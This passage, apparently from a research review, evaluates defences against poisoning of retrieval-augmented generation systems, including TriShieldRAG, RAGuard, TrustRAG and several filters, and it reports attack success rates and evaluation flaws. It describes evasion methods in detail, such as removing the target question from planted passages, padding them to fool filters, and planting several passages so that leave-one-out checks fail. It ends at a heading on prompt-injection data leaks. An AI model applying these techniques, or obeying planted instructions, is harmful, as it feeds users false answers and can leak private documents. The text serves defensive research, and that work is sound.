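Two preprints from 2026 test several defences together in one pipeline. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty and colleagues) combines three layers, which almost eliminated the PoisonedRAG attack until the attacker made one small change to the planted text. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues) combines two layers and reports no successful attacks with both in place, but its tests used much weaker attacks.

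### The three layers of TriShieldRAG

TriShieldRAG begins with a screen that looks for signs that someone has planted a document. The screen calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- p is high if the document keeps repeating the same words.
- a adds points for suspicious patterns: 0.5 if the document contains the target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and contains a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it contains a stock phrase such as "verified records".
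- o measures how far the document's embedding lies from the average of the corpus.

The screen blocks a document if

max[p, a, 0.7o + 0.3 max(p, a)] ≥ 0.5

The released code never calculates the corpus average, so o was zero throughout and the tests covered only repetition and patterns. Mohanty and colleagues also say the screen makes the same decisions whether it runs when a document arrives or after retrieval. This seems doubtful for the check that matters most, because users' questions usually aren't available when a document arrives.

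A reranker then orders the remaining passages by trust:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The provenance score is 1 for a trusted source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one labelled malicious. Consistency is the share of a passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. Relevance is the retriever's similarity score, which has the lowest weight because attackers write their text to raise it. The reranker drops any passage with a trust score below 0.35.

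Finally, three models from different vendors (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) each answer from the same remaining passages. The system accepts an answer if at least two models give it. If all three disagree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote. A question can therefore take six model calls instead of one.

### Leaving out the question

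Mohanty and colleagues reused the PoisonedRAG study's target questions, planted passages and full Natural Questions corpus of 2.68 million passages, and again retrieved five passages per question. They also tested on HotpotQA, and averaged the results over four runs on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA.

The adaptive attack removed the target question from the start of each planted passage and gave the passage an ordinary title. The false claims stayed the same, and the attacker needed no access to the retriever or the models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

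| Corpus and attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, question left out | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original attack | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, question left out | 86% | 85% |

The screen provided nearly all the protection against the original attack. On Natural Questions, all 500 planted passages scored exactly 0.5, solely because they contained the question, and the screen blocked them only because its rule includes 0.5. Without the question, their scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 and all 500 got through. The screen also let through every passage written without the question for HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The 1% in the table is therefore almost no evidence of how well the reranker or the vote works, because planted text rarely reached them.

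The undefended ASR on Natural Questions is 79% for one attack and 56% for the other, probably because including the question in the planted passages also helped them get retrieved. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, including the question improved retrieval on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA, which would also explain why leaving it out made so little difference to the undefended ASR on HotpotQA.

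Mohanty and colleagues say that the attacker loses nothing by leaving out the question. On Natural Questions, leaving it out lowers the attack success rate by 23 percentage points when there is no defence. An attacker who can choose whether to include the question would succeed 79% of the time against the undefended system and 62% against TriShieldRAG, so the screen helps somewhat by ruling out the stronger attack. This benefit is fragile, since an attacker could probably recover much of the loss by rewording the question instead of removing it. On HotpotQA, the same attacker's success rate falls only from 89% to 85%.

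The preprint is inconsistent about whether an evaluation against an attacker who evades the screen took place. Its review of earlier work lists this evaluation as "essential future work", but the threat model and the results describe one, and an appendix lists the outcomes by question. The "future work" statement is probably left over from an earlier version, which the paper mentions several times. The text is also inconsistent on smaller points, such as whether there were three or four runs.

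### Did the extra layers do harm?

Mohanty and colleagues call the defence actively harmful on Natural Questions, where the attack success rate was about six points higher with it than without. Their appendix shows that the full system did worse on roughly 20 of the 100 questions and better on seven. On six questions, the undefended system never gave the false answer in four runs, but the full system gave it every time. For example, the full system answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who proposed evolution in 1859.

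Their explanation is that planted passages share a lot of vocabulary, so the reranker gives them high consistency scores and can rank them above genuine ones. When the models disagree, the system then discards a genuine passage as the least trusted and repeats the vote with the remaining passages.

Their own measurements fit this poorly. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of planted passages, the second round never discarded a genuine passage when three or more of the five passages were planted, even though the attack succeeded most often in those cases.

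Adding weaker models may explain more of the harm. The undefended system used one model and TriShieldRAG used three, and the paper describes several questions on which Claude answered correctly or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Giving the same three models the unfiltered passages would have separated the effect of the added models from the effect of the filtering.

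### Why three models agreed on wrong answers

The later layers added so little protection because both assess the retrieved passages as a group. The reranker scores each passage partly by its resemblance to the others, and the three models receive the same prompt. Planted passages that dominate the group can therefore cause both layers to fail at once, so multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would badly underestimate the risk.

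The next table comes from the experiment with a fixed number of planted passages, which used Natural Questions and the adaptive attack. Agreement is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planted passages among the five | ASR | Average agreement between models | Questions on which the second round discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
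| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement between the models was 0.94 when all the passages were genuine and 0.96 when all of them were planted, so an operator who saw only the agreement couldn't tell a well-supported answer from a completely poisoned one. The second vote, which is meant to catch problems, rarely takes place when the models all repeat the same false claim.

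As the number of planted passages rose from zero to four, agreement fell and the ASR rose. Low agreement therefore gave some warning, and Mohanty and colleagues go too far in describing agreement as "anti-correlated" with correctness. The warning disappeared when the attacker controlled the whole context. Even without an attack, the second vote discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions only because the models had worded their answers differently.

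The reranker's cut-off is also too low to remove typical planted passages. In the experiments, these passages carried a label marking them as malicious, so they received the lowest provenance score. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because an operator who could label such passages would hardly need the defence. Even with the label, planted passages on Natural Questions had an average trust score between 0.39 and 0.44, above the cut-off of 0.35.

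Without the label, the planted passages would receive the provenance score of an unknown source, as the genuine passages did, and their trust scores would rise by 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18. Even a single planted passage among five would then have an average trust score of 0.568, compared with 0.555 for the genuine ones, so the reranker would on average rank it higher.

### How many planted passages are too many?

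Mohanty and colleagues originally predicted that the consistency score would favour genuine passages as long as they made up more than half of the retrieved set. They tested this by raising the fraction of planted passages until their average consistency score exceeded that of the genuine ones.

On Natural Questions, when one of five passages was planted, its average consistency was 0.524, just below the 0.534 of the genuine passages. When two were planted, the planted passages averaged 0.633 and the genuine ones 0.501. Linear interpolation between these results gives equal averages at a poison fraction of 0.214.

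| Corpus | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold | Planted passages among five needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.214 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 | 0.251 | 2 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.5 | 0.558 | 3 |

The prediction was based on the number of passages, but the score measures how many words they share. Passages written to support the same false claim use much of the same vocabulary, so two of them can look more consistent than three genuine passages by different writers. MS-MARCO is different because its genuine passages are web snippets full of standard phrases, so they resemble one another too.

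The researchers tried to predict the threshold with a formula based on the average similarity within each group of passages. Before measuring MS-MARCO, they recorded a prediction that its threshold would be below 0.214. The measured value was more than twice that, so they rejected the formula. Operators who use this kind of score therefore have to measure the threshold on their own corpus.

According to the paper, the original prediction overstated the safe range by about a factor of two on Natural Questions. With five passages, the score therefore fails at two planted passages instead of three. Even below the threshold, a single planted passage (a poison fraction of 0.2) succeeded on 13% of questions.

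### A trained retriever and a leave-one-out filter

The RAGuard of Kumar and colleagues shares its name with the filter by Cheng and colleagues, but it is a different system. Its first layer is a retriever trained to rank false passages below genuine ones. The researchers had a language model rewrite genuine passages by adding false statements, reversing facts or inserting faulty reasoning. They then trained the retriever with the loss

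L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is the similarity to the question q, d⁺ is the genuine passage and d⁻ is the false one. The loss reaches zero once the genuine passage scores at least 0.2 higher.

The other layer, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), tests how much each retrieved passage affects the answer. The generator answers once from all five passages and then five more times, each time without one of them. ZKIP gives each passage the score

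A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

where s is now the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is left out. ZKIP removes the passage with the highest score. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the model's parameters, though it does need the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes.

The next table shows the number of successful attacks on Natural Questions, calculated from the rates in the paper. A question counts as attacked only if the retriever returned a poisoned passage for it.

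| Poisoned share of the dataset | Questions attacked | Neither layer | Trained retriever only | ZKIP only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise the condition with 10% poisoning, where five attacks succeeded with the trained retriever and seven with the ordinary one. The trained retriever did worse in the other three conditions. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that the training protects answers, even though the attacks used the same kinds of rewritten passages as the training. The training did help the retriever find genuine passages. At 10% poisoning, the right passage was in the top five for 31.9% of questions, up from 25.9%.

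ZKIP stopped every attack in the tests, but the tests included few attacks. Zero successes in 69 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and zero in 190 with up to about 1.6%. The way success is measured also favours ZKIP. An attack counts as successful only if the poisoned passage ranks above the genuine one and misleads the model, so removing the poisoned passage counts as complete protection even if the answer is still wrong. At 30% poisoning, adding ZKIP to the trained retriever lowered the share of questions with the right passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%, so it must have removed some genuine passages.

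The attacks were also much weaker than those used to test TriShieldRAG. Kumar and colleagues excluded planted commands, attempts to shift opinions, floods of irrelevant text, hidden triggers, hostile user questions and attacks that use a model's parameters. They didn't test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who adapts to ZKIP. No question had more than one poisoned passage among the five.

This last limit matters most, because ZKIP relies on the answer changing when it leaves out a poisoned passage. If several passages make the same false claim, the answer stays the same whichever one is missing. The problem is realistic. Dahal and Xiong examined 92 successful PoisonedRAG cases with five planted passages each, and in 91 of them a single planted passage was enough to produce the false answer. ZKIP might also remove the only genuine passage in such a set, because the model could become more certain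 once nothing contradicts the false claim. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's central weakness. They have written a version that removes several passages one after another, but report no results for it.

### Separate reading or different models?

Mohanty and colleagues conclude from their failed vote that independence comes from reading passages separately, as RobustRAG does, rather than from using models from different vendors. Their experiments support the point about vendors better than the point about separate reading, which they never tested.

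Research on ordinary errors also suggests that different models are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two collections of test results and found that, when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't always select it. Neither result depends on the models reading the same poisoned passages, and sharing those passages would presumably make the problem worse.

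Some direct evidence supports separate reading. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) keep all the passages in one prompt but stop the model from connecting one passage with another as it processes them. They report that this substantially improves performance under attack, and that adding it to existing defences works better than using those defences alone. The model is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from separating the passages.

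But separation doesn't stop every attack. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tests an attack that uses a single planted passage against a defence modelled on RobustRAG. The defence lowered the ASR on all three datasets but left it at 43% on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS-MARCO. The attack wasn't adapted to the defence, and one that was might succeed more often. The test also didn't measure how the defence affects accuracy when there is no attack. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) criticises RobustRAG on this point, arguing that it discards too much context.

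The inference therefore seems right in a limited sense. Reading passages separately limits how much one bad passage can affect the interpretation of the others, which adding a second model that reads the same prompt can't do. A different model can still help when the first misreads good evidence. Neither approach guarantees protection when most of the passages are planted. A fair test would give the same passages to one model one at a time and to three models that each read them all in one prompt, then compare accuracy and attack success rate.

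### Layers that each stop some attacks

The tests of these two systems don't show whether layered defences work in general, because neither test had two layers that each stopped only some of the attacks. In TriShieldRAG, the screen stopped either nearly everything or nothing. In RAGuard, ZKIP left no successful attacks for the trained retriever to prevent. It is therefore unclear whether partly effective layers would stop the same attacks or different ones. Finding out would require running every combination of layers against attacks that sometimes get past each one. Mohanty and colleagues plan to test their layers individually but haven't yet.

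The results also provide little evidence about layers that use other kinds of information. Apart from the artificial provenance label, both systems rely on a text's content, its similarity to other text or its effect on the answer. A signed record of who wrote a document, or a limit on what an agent may do, might still work when all the retrieved text is convincing.

A third study, *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), gives a more encouraging example of layering. Its attack plants one fluent document per question and succeeds on 55–58% of questions when there is no defence. Combining defences at retrieval with separate reading of the passages reduced this to 25.6%, but made responses take six times as long. The strongest combination reduced it to 21.3%. When the attacker adapted to a reranker, the planted documents regained 6.2% in retrieval rate, but this does not show how often they changed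 the answer.

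## What do the usual security scores leave out?

Most published results for defences are attack success rates (ASRs) or detection scores. An ASR doesn't show which answers a defence changed or whether the system really endorsed the attacker's claim. A detection score depends on how the testers wrote the planted passages and where they set the filter's threshold. Two preprints from October 2026 examine these gaps. Dahal and Xiong compare individual answers with and without a defence. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tests which features of planted text affect how filters respond, and whether the filters' thresholds still work once that text changes.

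### Four answers to each question

In Dahal and Xiong's method, Aligned RAG Evaluation, the system answers each question four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval and defence on or off. The question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings stay the same. An answer counts as target-positive if it contains the target answer. A stricter criterion requires the answer to endorse it.

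Write r for the share of target-positive answers, with c or p for clean or poisoned retrieval and 0 or 1 for the defence off or on. Prevention P is the share of all questions on which the defence turns a target-positive answer into a negative one under poisoned retrieval. Introduction J is the share on which it does the reverse. Then

net reduction: N = P − J = r(p,0) − r(p,1)

change with clean retrieval: H = r(c,1) − r(c,0)

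contrast: N + H = [r(p,0) − r(c,0)] − [r(p,1) − r(c,1)]

The contrast is the amount by which the defence shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval.

Dahal and Xiong ran this on 100 HotpotQA questions, with five retrieved passages and one planted passage per question, and Llama-3-8B as the generator. They adapted two published defences, TrustRAG and the keyword version of RobustRAG, and added a simple prompt instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. Without a defence, 60 of the 100 answers contained the target under poisoned retrieval, and 17 did under clean retrieval. The table shows the effect of each defence.

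| Defence | Prevented (P) | Introduced (J) | Net reduction (N) | Clean-retrieval change (H) | Contrast (N + H) | Target answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 15 | 15 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 60 |
| Cautious prompt | 7 | 19 | −12 | −13 | −25 | 72 |
| TrustRAG | 20 | 20 | 0 | +12 | +12 | 60 |

Comparing the ASR with and without a defence gives N, so an ordinary test counts introductions against a defence. But a tester who saw only 60 before and 60 after would probably conclude that TrustRAG had done nothing, when it had changed the result for 40 questions. A developer could look at those 40 and try to remove the introductions while keeping the preventions.

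The contrast is a poor score on its own. TrustRAG has the highest contrast in the table only because its answers contained the target more often without an attack. Poisoning therefore made less difference, but the system was no safer. Dahal and Xiong warn about this and report the contrast only alongside its two parts.

With five planted passages per question, the picture was much clearer. TrustRAG prevented 65 target answers and introduced one, which left 32 of 96.

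### Mentioning a claim and endorsing it

These counts come from string matching, a literal search for the target answer that the PoisonedRAG study also used. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that TrustRAG had changed in the test with one planted passage. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

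TrustRAG is especially likely to produce such answers. *TrustRAG* (2025), the paper that introduced it, says the model can use its own knowledge to rebut malicious documents, and a rebuttal usually has to name the claim it rebuts. TrustRAG's answers are also long, with a median of about 170 words in a separate test on clean questions, so they have more room to mention the target.

Dahal and Xiong then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the target. They gave the judge the question, the target, the correct answer and the system's answer, but not which defence had produced that answer. The judge could label an answer uncertain. The table shows both ways of counting for 100 questions per dataset, with one planted passage per question.

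| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed (uncertain) | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless when scored by string matching but is the best of the three when scored by the judge. On Natural Questions, it is slightly behind RobustRAG by string matching, with 46 target answers against 42, but ahead by the judge's labels, with seven endorsements against 20. Both results hold even if every uncertain TrustRAG answer is counted as an endorsement. Its total would then be 21 on HotpotQA, below the 35 confirmed endorsements without a defence, and 18 on Natural Questions, below the 20 with RobustRAG.

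The hand check on HotpotQA implies a net gain of only ten questions, whereas the judge's count fell by 24. The two results are compatible because the hand check covered only answers whose string label had changed. For another 40 questions, the answers contained the target both with and without TrustRAG, and some of the answers with TrustRAG presumably mentioned the target only to reject it.

The cautious prompt did worse than no defence, by 26 questions when scored by the judge and by 12 when scored by string matching. An operator might well add such a prompt, assuming it can't do any harm.

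Endorsements can drop without the answers being useful. Dahal and Xiong also had the judge grade the correctness of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean questions per dataset, and it marked 147 as uncertain on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions. They therefore leave open how much TrustRAG lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had found a substantial drop in RAG Security Bench.

String matching can both miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes. *PURPOSE* (2026), an attack paper, describes a scoring rule that counts an attack as failed whenever the correct answer appears in the response. This rule misses hedged responses that give both the correct and the false answer. It also fails when the false answer contains the correct one, as "New York" contains "York". *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives an example of a false success, where the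 target answer is "no" and the system replies "I do not know".

Using a language model instead of string matching solves these problems only if the model is given the right question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* asks its judge whether the response contains the target answer, and Dekel and colleagues also count inclusion as success when they recheck their results with a judge. A response that mentions the target answer only to reject it could still count as a success under either rule. *PURPOSE* counts answers that give both versions as successes, while *Logic Hijacking of RAG* requires an endorsement. Judged ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

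Automatic judges of whether an attack succeeded seem fairly accurate. In *ToxicRAG*, three researchers labelled 300 attacks by hand, and the automatic judge agreed with their majority vote on 285. The paper notes that the humans and the model could share some errors. A manual review of 150 verdicts for *Logic Hijacking of RAG* found 98% correct.

Dahal and Xiong's own check was harder because they deliberately included many disputed and uncertain cases. Their judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 answers and agreed with the human labels on 64 of them. It was uncertain about another 26. Dahal and Xiong did the human labelling themselves, without seeing which system had written each answer.

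A simple storage error can greatly change a defence's score. An early version of the test software saved only the first line of each RobustRAG answer. On HotpotQA, those first lines showed 23 target answers with one planted passage and 26 with five, while the complete answers showed 60 and 91.

The study has further limits. It tested adapted versions of the defences, which Dahal and Xiong say are not exact reproductions, and it used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The 100 questions per dataset share planted passages in groups of ten, so they provide less information than 100 independent questions would. The researchers account for this in their confidence intervals, which are wide. TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA is zero, for example, with an interval from −12 to 13.

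### Attacks with more passages, or with half of the evidence

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that check the retrieved passages and make the system refuse to answer if the passages look suspicious. Two of these detectors measure how unevenly the retriever's similarity scores are spread over the five passages. The researchers set the thresholds on 500 clean questions so that about 1% of clean retrievals would trigger a refusal.

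On HotpotQA with one planted passage, each of the two detectors caught 59 of the 60 attacks that string matching counted as successful. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. A single planted passage stands out because it matches the question much better than the others. With five, all the retrieved passages were planted, so there were no ordinary ones to compare them with. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught 32 and 36 of 64 attacks with one planted passage, and only one of 92 with five. The pattern was similar with Mistral-7B as the generator.

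A different threshold would not have helped. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For these two detectors, it fell from 0.999 to 0.46. Even with thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 20% of clean retrievals, no detector in the study caught more than four of the 96.

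Other detectors have the opposite weakness. *GuardRAG* (2026) presents a filter that looks for suspicious clusters among the retrieved passages, but says the pattern may be too weak to detect when only a few passages are planted. A test that always plants the same number of passages could therefore make either kind of detector look much better than the other. Using both might cover more cases, though *GuardRAG* also warns that its filter can mistake harmless passages that agree closely for a coordinated attack.

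An attacker may need to supply only part of the evidence, so the number of planted passages isn't the only thing that matters. In what Dahal and Xiong call a split-knowledge attack, the target answer follows only from combining a planted passage with a genuine one. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. A genuine passage names the director, and the planted passage gives a false birthplace for that person without mentioning the film.

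To test whether an answer depends on combining genuine evidence (A) with a planted passage (B), Dahal and Xiong have the system answer from four sets of passages: A + B + O, A + O, B + O, and O, where O is the remaining retrieved passages. They count a case as strict only if the target answer appears with the first set and with none of the other three.

The test covered 311 HotpotQA cases with Llama-3-8B. The answer contained the target in 27 cases, seven of them strict. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage alone produced the target answer, so the attack was ordinary poisoning. The retriever returned both A and B in only 149 cases, which limited how often the combination could work. A different retriever gave two strict cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave none, even though ordinary poisoning still worked on it.

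So split-knowledge attacks were rare here, and Dahal and Xiong present the test as a diagnostic, not as evidence of a stronger attack. The test might still underestimate an attacker who optimises the planted passage. *InceptionRAG*, which had much higher success rates, uses a related idea but plants all the parts itself. In its example, one passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games and another says that the same country won those Games and the 2018 World Cup. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) combines the two approaches by planting four passages that directly support the false answer and a fifth that complements them.

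These attacks are a problem for any filter that assesses passages one at a time, since each passage may look unremarkable. Kumar and Sahaym state that their filter's decision rule doesn't cover sets of individually harmless passages.

### What the test passages give away

A filter can also score well because the planted passages in the test share a feature that has little to do with being false. The obvious candidate is the target question, which black-box PoisonedRAG places at the start of each passage. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences to see how common this is.

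- Eight verifiably used passages that contain the target question. They include the evaluations of RAGForensics and TriShieldRAG, and RAG Security Bench.
- Five used passages with another conspicuous feature, such as repeated text or an unusual length.
- Two used passages without the question, for example genuine ones that a language model had rewritten.
- For six, the published material didn't settle the matter.

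Planted passages can be identifiable by length alone. In the evaluation of D-SCAN, a detector based on the generator's attention, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones always had 100. Counting words gives an AUROC of 0.999 on that test.

Two teams can also report using PoisonedRAG's passages when they used different texts. The released archive stores only the part with the false claim, and the released code adds the question. If a team takes passages straight from the archive, the question is missing, so the test is harder for filters that look for it.

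Near-perfect detection of passages that contain the question is no evidence that a filter would recognise a false claim written differently. Results from such passages can still be valid. RAGForensics, for example, judges passages by the answer they support, whether or not they contain the question.

Kumar and Sahaym tested this on PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions by deleting only the question at the start of each one. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions, compared with 99% before. Every filter scored the same ten candidate passages per question. The table gives each filter's miss rate and false-positive rate at its normal threshold.

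| Filter | Miss rate, question included | Miss rate, question deleted | False-positive rate, included and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5%, 0.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned filter | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
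| Search for the question only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

The last row is a reference that checks little more than whether the passage contains the question. When the question was included, it did better than RAGuard on both measures.

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so its ranking became worse as well as its decisions. One of its three tests looks for unusual similarity to the question. Cheng and colleagues justify that test by saying that attackers must make their passages closely resemble the question to get them retrieved. The 93% retrieval rate suggests that a passage can be retrieved without being unusually similar to the question.

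In the original RAGuard experiments, Cheng and colleagues concentrated on white-box attacks, while this test used the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. Kumar and Sahaym found no released code for RAGuard and wrote their own version from the paper. The result shows that the filter's published rules depend heavily on a feature that an attacker can easily remove.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender were less affected because they compare the retrieved passages with one another, and five planted passages that support the same claim remain similar after the question is removed. Their results therefore look more robust, but planting five similar passages is also part of PoisonedRAG's design. An attacker who plants one passage, or several that differ more, would remove that similarity too.

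Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of these two filters. When the filters received the top five passages from the original PoisonedRAG retriever, deleting the question lowered TrustRAG's removal rate for planted passages from 99% to 85% and RAGDefender's from 71% to 60%. With the question included, TrustRAG left no passages for 84 of the 100 questions, because nearly everything in the top five was planted. Its removal rate on that test is therefore little evidence of whether it can pick out the planted passages from a mixed set.

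### When the ranking is good but the threshold is wrong

A filter has to decide which passages to remove, so it needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Here is an invented example of a filter that removes any passage that scores 0.5 or higher.

| Passage | Score before the attacker's edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Malicious 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
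| Harmless 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both malicious passages rank above both harmless ones before and after the edit, so the AUROC is 1 each time. But the edit lowers both malicious scores below the 0.5 threshold, so the miss rate rises from 0% to 100%. A paper that reported only the AUROC would make the filter look perfect in both cases.

Kumar and Sahaym produced something close to this with passages planted in a medical corpus. The planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, so the researchers padded them to normal length. One version used ordinary sentences from the corpus as padding. Another used the same sentences with the words shuffled, which kept the length and vocabulary but removed the meaning. The table shows the miss rates at each filter's usual threshold.

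| Filter | No padding | Ordinary sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned filter | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 0% | 78% | 83% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 6% | 36% | 0% |

With shuffled padding, the learned filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed nearly every planted passage. The retriever still found most of them, so 94% of all planted passages reached the prompt, compared with none before. At a threshold that removed 5% of harmless passages, the filter would have missed only 32% of the planted ones, so most of the failure came from the threshold rather than the scores.

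Padding a planted passage with ordinary sentences lowers its average perplexity, which makes it look more natural. Padding it with shuffled words raises the perplexity, so RAGuard and the perplexity filter both caught everything again. The filters' results therefore depended on the content of the padding, not the added length, and Kumar and Sahaym withdrew an earlier claim based on the perplexity result.

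The researchers examined their own filter more closely and found that it had learned to treat short passages as malicious, so extra words made it more likely to let a passage through. When they retrained it without length as a feature, its miss rate with shuffled padding fell from 99% to 3%. A gradient-boosted tree, a different kind of model, used all the original features, including length, and missed nothing. The extreme failure is therefore partly due to the poor calibration of one filter that no one else uses.

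Operators can fix some threshold failures using only harmless text, for instance by choosing a threshold that removes a fixed share of it. When Kumar and Sahaym tried a version of this against padding with ordinary sentences, the miss rate fell modestly, from 98% to 75%, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Changing the threshold can't help when the scores no longer rank malicious passages above harmless ones. This happened in the medical corpus when the researchers both deleted the question and padded the passages, which left an AUROC of 0.503, close to chance. That edit also made the attack weaker, because the retriever returned only 18% of the changed passages.

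A miss rate can also mislead without a figure for how much harmless text the filter removed. In the financial corpus, TrustRAG's first stage missed less than 1% of planted passages but removed 66.5% of the harmless ones. An earlier draft of *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reported a near-zero miss rate in the medical corpus for DRS, a filter that looks for unusual shifts in the embeddings. The researchers later found an error in their version of the filter, which had been blocking 94.5% of the harmless passages. After the correction, DRS removed 3.5% of the harmless passages and missed 70% of the planted ones.

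Even a moderate false-positive rate matters when a system retrieves many passages. If a filter removes 5% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will remove at least one passage from about 40% of harmless sets of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Kumar and Sahaym measured an average false-positive rate of 9.8% for RAGuard across four corpora, just under the 10% that its cut-offs allow.

The survey counts 12 of its 21 evaluations as reporting no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Its table marks ten of these with a plain "no", so the total must include two less clear cases. One of these may be RobustRAG, which has no such rate to report because it doesn't classify passages. Only one evaluation reports an AUROC or another measure of ranking, so this literature more often omits how much harmless text is lost than the threshold behind a good AUROC.

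### Can a tester predict which results are too good?

Kumar and Sahaym propose checking the planted passages before running any filter. Their first measure, containment, is the share of planted passages that include the target question word for word. The second, length overlap, is the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus. If containment is high or length overlap is low, a filter could succeed simply by detecting the copied question or the unusual length.

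The two measures describe their four corpora reasonably well. In the medical corpus, every planted passage contained the question and none had a normal length, and several unrelated filters caught them all. The clue that mattered to the learned filter also varied by corpus. Deleting the question raised its miss rate by about one percentage point in the medical corpus and 42 points in the financial one. Padding raised it by 98 points in the medical corpus and about one point in the financial one. Testing only one of these edits could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

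The measures were much less useful for predicting individual results. Across 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, they gave the wrong direction for 40, which is not much better than guessing. Kumar and Sahaym restrict their claim to whole corpora and call it a hypothesis because they had only four. A tester could reasonably use the measures to spot a test that is too easy, but not to predict which filter will fail on a harder one.

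The experiments were also small. Each corpus had 21,000 to 34,000 documents and 40 evaluation questions, and all the main tests used one small retriever. The researchers generated the planted text themselves in 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, and they re-implemented seven published defences. After a conference rejected an earlier version of the work, the researchers withdrew all its numerical results and rewrote the software. The deletion test on PoisonedRAG's own passages is the most convincing part, because it changes one feature of text that other researchers wrote. Its result also agrees with the collapse of TriShieldRAG's screen under the same edit.

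Almost all these measurements stop at the prompt. The one experiment that continued to the final answer used a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, scored its answers by string matching and didn't include the edited passages. The rise in RAGuard's miss rate from 19% to 76% therefore doesn't show how many more users would have received a false answer.

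## How do private documents leak from a complete system, and is this tested?

Private documents can leak when an outsider plants instructions that make the system send the documents out, or when a user asks enough questions to piece them together from the answers. Security companies have shown that planted instructions work on commercial products, but most academic tests of leakage involve an attacker who asks questions.

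### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

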